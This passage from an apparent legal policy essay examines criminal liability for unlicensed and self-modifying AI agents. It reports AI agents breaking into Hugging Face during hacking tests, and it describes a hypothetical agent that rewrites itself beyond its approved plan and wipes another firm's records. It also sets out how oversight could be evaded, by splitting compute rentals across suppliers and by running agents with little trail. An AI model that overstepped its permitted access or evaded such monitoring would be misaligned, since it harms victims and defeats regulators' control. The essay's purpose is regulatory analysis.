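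English courts used to look for a company's "directing mind and will", which in a large company meant a handful of people at the top. According to the law firm CMS's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, Parliament loosened the test for a list of economic crimes in 2023 and for all crimes from 29 June 2026. A company now commits an offence if one of its senior managers does so within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, as Osborne Clarke's *Business crime* explains. According to Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the term "senior manager" probably covers anyone with a significant role in deciding how to manage a substantial part of the organisation, whatever their job title. The head of research would probably qualify, but the engineer wouldn't. If only the engineer knew about the missing licence, an American company could be guilty of a crime that requires knowledge, but an English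 one probably couldn't.

Both rules are hard to apply when no single person knew enough. OpenAI's staff, for example, had separate warnings before the July tests, but apparently nobody connected them. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court held that a bank knew whatever its employees collectively knew. Diamantis notes that few courts outside that circuit have followed it. Even if they did, combining employees' knowledge may not prove recklessness, since two people can each have half of a warning without either recognising the danger.

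Krook prefers an approach from Australia, where courts can find a company's state of mind in its systems and policies. Under that approach, prosecutors could argue that it was reckless to run hacking tests with no procedure for passing earlier warnings to whoever approved the tests.

### When no employee did anything wrong

An agent can also do damage that no employee chose or expected. Diamantis describes the 2015 death of Wanda Holbrook, who worked at a car-parts plant. An assembly robot bypassed its safety protocols, entered an area it wasn't supposed to enter, and crushed her head. Her husband sued five robotics companies, but he couldn't simply argue that one of them had killed her. He had to find a person's earlier careless act that had indirectly led to her death.

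Diamantis would let courts treat a robot's act as a company's own only if the company controls the system and claims a substantial share of the benefits. The power to monitor, change and shut down the system would show control. More than one company might meet this test. The test suits self-modifying agents fairly well because it depends on who controls the system now, not on who wrote the code that did the damage.

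However, the test covers only acts, so prosecutors would still have to prove fault, which Diamantis would infer from patterns of harmful conduct. A later article, *Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022), goes further and proposes holding the company liable as if the algorithm were a human employee.

Slabe would create a new offence instead. The prosecution would have to prove that a company developed and deployed an AI system, and that the system caused harm above a set threshold. The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Slabe adapted this from a 2023 British law, under which a large organisation is guilty if someone acting for it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

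The attack on Hugging Face shows how the two proposals differ. OpenAI controlled the agents and stood to benefit from the test results, so under Diamantis's approach the break-in could count as OpenAI's own act. Prosecutors would then have to show that OpenAI had the intent hacking laws require, perhaps by pointing to a series of similar incidents. Under Slabe's offence, they would need to prove only the harm, OpenAI's connection with it, and that a test counts as deployment, which is doubtful. OpenAI would then have to defend its isolation and monitoring of the agents. A trial is better suited to judging those precautions than intent, because the company has the records and a court can compare its precautions with other laboratories'.

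Slabe objects that Diamantis's approach ignores the quality of a company's safeguards. That criticism is fair when an algorithm is treated exactly like an employee. It is less fair to the 2021 version of the approach, which leaves fault to a separate test that could take safeguards into account.

Slabe's wording covers whoever "developed and deployed" the system that did the harm, which leaves a gap when two companies each develop part of it. A start-up that builds and deploys System C, the coding agent that rewrites its own tools, on another company's model has developed only part of the system. The model's maker developed the rest and may never have heard of System C, so each company could deny having both developed and deployed it. The statute should make clear that whoever assembles an agent counts as its developer.

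Neither proposal could replace a permission rule, because both apply only after something has gone wrong. But Slabe's offence would be a useful addition to one, because it would cover a laboratory that caused serious harm without considering the danger. A crime of recklessness would not cover that case.

### The executives

American law has long held some executives responsible for offences they knew nothing about. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a small company that repackaged drugs and shipped them under its own label. Some of the drugs were adulterated or mislabelled, and nobody had shown that he knew. The Court held that the crime covered everyone with "a responsible share" in the unlawful shipment. It reasoned that if only companies were liable, some would treat the fines as a licence fee. It left prosecutors,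 judges and juries to decide which employees have such a share.

The rule also applies to the heads of very large companies. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees, over rodents that inspectors had found in its Baltimore warehouse. He was fined $50 on each of five counts. Park testified that he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates", but the Food and Drug Administration had already written to him about similar conditions in Philadelphia, where mostly the same people were in charge. The Court held that people with authority over such matters must look for violations and take measures to prevent them. An executive who was powerless to prevent the violation has a defence.

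The penalties can be much heavier than Park's. Austin and Peter DeCoster ran an egg company linked to a 2010 salmonella outbreak that may have made 56,000 people ill. According to the National Law Review's *Petition to Supreme Court Denied for DeCosters (Strict Criminal Liability)* (2017), they pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, and the judge sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine. They appealed, arguing that the prison sentences were unconstitutional, but the Eighth Circuit upheld them in *United States v. Austin DeCoster* (2016).

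If Congress applied this rule to AI licences, the chief executive in the example would probably be guilty. She had the power to stop the run, and telling staff to get the licences was no more than Park had done. The rule would give executives a strong reason to check that their companies have licences. But Justice Murphy objected in *Dotterweich* that guilt is personal, and his objection is stronger when prison is possible. A reasonable compromise would be to fine executives who fail to check and reserve prison for those who knew a licence was missing.

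### The engineer

ControlAI's draft bill for Britain would reach many more people. Section 22 applies to anyone "wholly or partly responsible" for another person's offence, and to anyone who takes part in activities that contribute to it. It would treat them as having committed the offence too. If the draft covered the unlicensed run, everyone in the example could be guilty, and so could a technician who replaced faulty chips in the data centre. Ordinary English law on accomplices is narrower. Krook quotes the rule that an accomplice must at least know "the essential matters" of the crime.

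The draft gives individuals a defence, but they have to show that all of the following are true:

1. They had no intention of taking part in activities that might amount to an offence or contribute to one.
2. They could not reasonably have known that they were doing so.
3. They took all reasonable steps to make sure that they were not.

Suppose the engineer slowly realises what the project is, objects, and resigns. If a court decides that she should have realised a month earlier, she fails the second condition, and her resignation can't make up for it. The maximum sentence for the main offences is life imprisonment, although the judge would have to consider how much control she had. It would be fairer to require proof that a junior employee knew what the project was, and to impose the duty to investigate only on people with the power to stop it.

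### After the system has changed itself

Suppose a regulator licenses an AI system, C, with a pre-approved plan for how it may change itself. A customer gives C an administrator's password, and C then rewrites itself in a way the plan doesn't allow and wipes another company's records. The developer didn't write the harmful code, and the customer has never read any of C's code.

Singapore's Penal Code Review Committee proposed an offence in 2018 that would suit this case. Anyone with a computer program "under their care", meaning they have lawful authority to use, stop or direct it, would have to take reasonable steps to prevent it from injuring people or endangering the public if it was likely to do so. The maximum penalty would be a year in prison and a fine of 5,000 Singapore dollars. The customer could switch C off, so C was under the customer's care. It may have been under the developer's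 care too, if the developer kept a way to stop it remotely. Giannini and Kwik criticise the offence as far too broad. It also covers "annoyance to the public", and doesn't clearly require the person to know that harm was likely.

The law on self-driving vehicles divides responsibility more sharply. Under the scheme proposed by Britain's law commissions, the person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for the way an authorised vehicle drives itself, unless they tamper with the system or fail to take over in time when alerted. France gives drivers a similar immunity and holds the manufacturer responsible for deaths and injuries if it was at fault. A licence for C could likewise protect customers who keep to the approved settings. If those settings ruled out an administrator's password, the customer would be responsible for the wiped records, and if they allowed one, the developer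 would be.

The law would also have to deal with timing. If C departs from its plan overnight, it becomes an unauthorised system at that moment, and under strict liability its developer is guilty before anyone has noticed. The licence could instead give the developer a fixed time, perhaps an hour, to detect such a change and undo it. The crime would then be to keep the changed system running after that time, or to have no monitoring that could have caught the change.

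### Downloadable models and home users

A company that publishes a model's weights may never run an agent. If someone else downloads the model and adds agent code that turns it into a self-modifying system, the publisher has not broken a rule against deploying such systems, because the weights couldn't change themselves when the company released them.

Prosecutors could try to hold the publisher responsible for what followed. Krook expects developers to reply that a user who breaks a model's safeguards also breaks the chain of causation. He would accept this defence only if the safeguards were good and the attack was sophisticated. Publishers of weights could rarely rely on it, since anyone can cheaply strip the safety training from a downloaded model. But if publishers were guilty of every later misuse, few would release capable models, and researchers who depend on such models would lose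 them. The law could instead require a separate licence to publish weights above a certain level of ability. The person who built C would then be responsible for it, and the publisher for releasing the weights without a licence.

The person who deploys the AI without permission may be a student with a computer at home. A small fine would be proportionate, but someone would first have to discover the breach. The draft bill's inspectors could not enter a private home. Krook points out that an open-source model may need no user account, so there may be no record of who gave the agent its instructions or what those instructions were.

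### What computing records would show

Large training runs are hard to hide. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second in theory, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, would therefore occupy about 29,000 of these chips for 100 days. The chips would draw roughly 40 megawatts, enough for a town, and the project would leave records of chip orders, building permits and electricity contracts.

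C leaves almost no trail. It can edit its code on an ordinary server that costs a few dollars a month and send requests to a model on another company's machines. Weight edits like those in Fan and colleagues' experiments would look much like any other small computing job.

Section 12 of the British draft is mainly designed to find the large runs. The Home Secretary would designate the main suppliers of computing power. They would have to record who their customers are, how much computing power each one gets and, as far as they know, what it is for. They would also have to report regularly the name of every customer with more than a set share of their capacity. A supplier of any size would have to report any customer it knew or suspected was using its computing power for an offence.

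A laboratory could try to stay below the reporting level. If the level were 5% and each supplier had 100,000 chips, a laboratory renting 4,900 from each of six suppliers would have enough for the run described above without appearing in any return. Training one model across six companies' data centres would be slow and awkward. An official could spot the pattern by comparing the full registers, but would have to think of looking, and the laboratory might have rented the chips under six names.

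The draft would miss C because it defines computing power as hardware designed mainly to speed up AI, so a company renting out ordinary servers would have no duty to report anything. The company that supplies C's model is better placed to detect C, because the requests it receives contain the code that C is rewriting. A legislature could require model suppliers to look for systems that rewrite their own code and report them. But suppliers would have to monitor a great deal of innocent work, and the requirement would not help find systems using models that people run on their own machines.

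Under section 25, inspectors could enter business premises, copy records and test an AI system, and could stop the company from watching the tests. But unless the premises were already subject to monitoring duties, inspectors would first need reasonable grounds to suspect one of the main offences. The Home Secretary could also order a company to preserve its systems and data, which matters when an agent can overwrite the evidence.

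Victims will not always supply those grounds. Slabe notes that after the attack, Hugging Face partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing, which made commercial sense for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. Other victims never noticed the break-ins. The developer's own staff are therefore likely to be the best source of evidence.

### Whistle-blowers and confessions

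Section 24 of the draft would give whistle-blowers an anonymous channel to a law enforcement authority, employment protection, and immunity from prosecution if they acted in good faith and took reasonable steps to prevent breaches. Retaliating against them would be a crime. But the immunity appears to be misdrafted, because it covers prosecution "under this Part", meaning Part 4, which deals with enforcement. The crimes of building superintelligence and automating AI research are in Parts 2 and 3. An engineer who had worked on such a project might therefore be immune from a charge of obstructing inspectors but still face a charge that carries a possible life sentence. Parliament would need to correct this, because the people who know most about a secret project usually helped to build it.

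Rewards might persuade more people to report breaches. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistle-blowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million. At those rates, an engineer whose report led to a $2 billion fine would receive at least $200 million. That is more than most people would earn by keeping quiet, but it would also tempt some to exaggerate.

Criminal liability can discourage companies from investigating themselves. Anthropic chose to search the old records that revealed its three intrusions. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 30% chance that its records contain a break-in that would count as a crime. If it searches and must report what it finds, it has a 30% chance of facing charges. If it doesn't search, and outsiders would discover only one break-in in 20, the chance falls to 1.5%, so its lawyers would probably advise against searching.

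Section 23 would require the government to set up a scheme so that fear of prosecution didn't stop people from reporting accidents. Only companies that could show they had taken certain precautions would benefit, so a careless company would still have good reason to keep quiet. The scheme would also reduce the liability of people who inform on others before they come under investigation themselves. Competition authorities use a similar offer to break up price-fixing cartels.

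In American aviation, a pilot who reports an accidental breach of the rules to NASA within ten days can generally avoid a penalty, though not for a crime or a deliberate violation. An AI law could similarly require laboratories to search their records for breaches, and punish those that didn't, but promise not to prosecute accidental breaches that a laboratory found and reported quickly. The promise should not cover a laboratory that knowingly ran an unlicensed system. Otherwise, a company could deploy one, profit from it, and then avoid prosecution by reporting itself.

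### Would the penalties deter anyone?

Under the British draft, a company convicted of one of the main offences could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover or £18 million, whichever is greater. Suppose a permission rule carried the same penalty, and a company with a turnover of $20 billion thought it had a 5% chance of conviction. The maximum fine would be $2 billion, so the expected fine would be at most $100 million, or 0.5% of turnover.

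If deploying three months before its competitors would earn the company $400 million, or 2% of turnover, it would gain by breaking the law. To remove that gain, the chance of conviction would have to rise above 20%, or the fine above 40% of turnover. The draft also allows a further fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the offence continues. Over 90 days this would add about 1.2% of annual turnover to the fine, but raise the expected cost only from 0.5% to 0.56% of turnover.

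The £18 million minimum is less severe for small companies than it looks, because a start-up with £2 million in assets can't pay it. Its expected loss is 5% of £2 million, or £100,000.

Prison changes the calculation because an executive can't pass it on to shareholders. Suppose the chief executive owns 1% of the company. She would have to weigh her $4 million share of the $400 million against a one in 20 chance of five years in prison. Many people who would risk the company's money would not take that risk. But her own chance of conviction is probably lower than the company's, since prosecutors would have to prove what she knew. If it were 1%, her expected time in prison would be about 18 days.

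A longer sentence would raise that average, but probably wouldn't deter people in proportion. In a 2013 review, the criminologist Daniel Nagin found much better evidence that people respond to the chance of getting caught than to the length of the sentence. Some executives may also consider the risk of punishment worth taking if they believe that the first company to build a superhuman AI will dominate the economy, or that a rival's version would be a disaster.

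Taking away the gain may work better than raising the penalty. Under section 26 of the draft, the Home Secretary could suspend an activity they reasonably believed broke the law, without waiting for a trial. If the regulator could find and switch off 80% of unlicensed systems as soon as they started, the expected gain in the example would fall from 2% of turnover to 0.4%, which is less than the expected fine. The court would also have to order a convicted company to give up the weights for destruction, which a company that had spent billions on training them might fear more than the fine.

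### Foreign developers

Under section 38 of the British draft, an offence must involve activities in the United Kingdom. This condition is met if a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place there. A laboratory that planned and managed its research in London could therefore be liable for training a model in a Texas data centre. If it moved its managers to Texas too, the law would no longer apply to it.

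An American company that served British customers from servers in Ireland would be a harder case, because almost all the work of running the system would happen outside Britain. Krook notes that Britain has extended its criminal law to companies abroad for bribery, fraud and tax evasion, and Parliament could do the same for AI. That would give a foreign company with British customers a reason to comply. But *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) points out that Britain lacks both America's direct influence over the AI industry and the EU's power to shape markets. A large developer might prefer to leave the British market. An American law would have much more effect, because most of the leading laboratories are in the United States.

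Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of capable models, which anyone in London or San Francisco can download for free. A publisher that did all its work in China would commit no offence under the British draft. Even if it did commit one, China doesn't extradite its own citizens. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and none of them is known to have stood trial. The only person who could realistically be prosecuted would be the user who turned the model into C.

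A government could forbid companies to use unlicensed foreign models, and check compliance in its own contracts and in industries it already inspects, such as banking. Banks would probably comply, because they are audited and have reputations to protect. Individuals could still download the model files from servers abroad.

### How often licensing crimes lead to prosecution

Genetically modified organisms are a useful comparison because, like software, they can copy themselves and spread. Britain's Environmental Protection Act 1990 makes releasing one without the required consent a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Prosecutions have been rare and the penalties small. In 1999 magistrates fined Monsanto £17,000 and another company £14,000 over a trial of modified oilseed rape. Both were working under a consent but had broken its conditions by failing to keep a proper pollen barrier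 around the trial.

Regulators have been much worse at finding organisms that nobody had applied to release. In 2015 the Finnish plant scientist Teemu Teeri noticed some orange petunias outside Helsinki's railway station. Petunias aren't naturally orange, and his tests showed that these contained a gene from maize. Growers in Europe and America had been selling such flowers for years without approval, and most didn't know they were genetically modified. In 2017 regulators told them to destroy the plants, but nobody seems to have faced charges.

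Some penalties in nuclear power, where reactors can't be hidden, have been heavier, again for companies that had a licence. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. Staff had misled the regulator about earlier inspections, which helped the plant avoid an early shutdown. The operator agreed to pay $28 million to settle the criminal case, and juries convicted two of its engineers, neither of whom went to prison.

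A frontier laboratory is like the nuclear operator. A regulator could put inspectors inside its large buildings, so the most likely crimes are breaking licence conditions or lying to get a licence. C's case is more like that of the petunias, since a regulator might learn about it only if an expert happened to notice something odd.

The small number of prosecutions doesn't prove that these laws failed. Most companies that need a licence get one, partly because their customers, insurers and lenders insist on it. A frontier laboratory would face the same pressure, but someone running C on a rented server has no lender or customer who will ask to see a licence.
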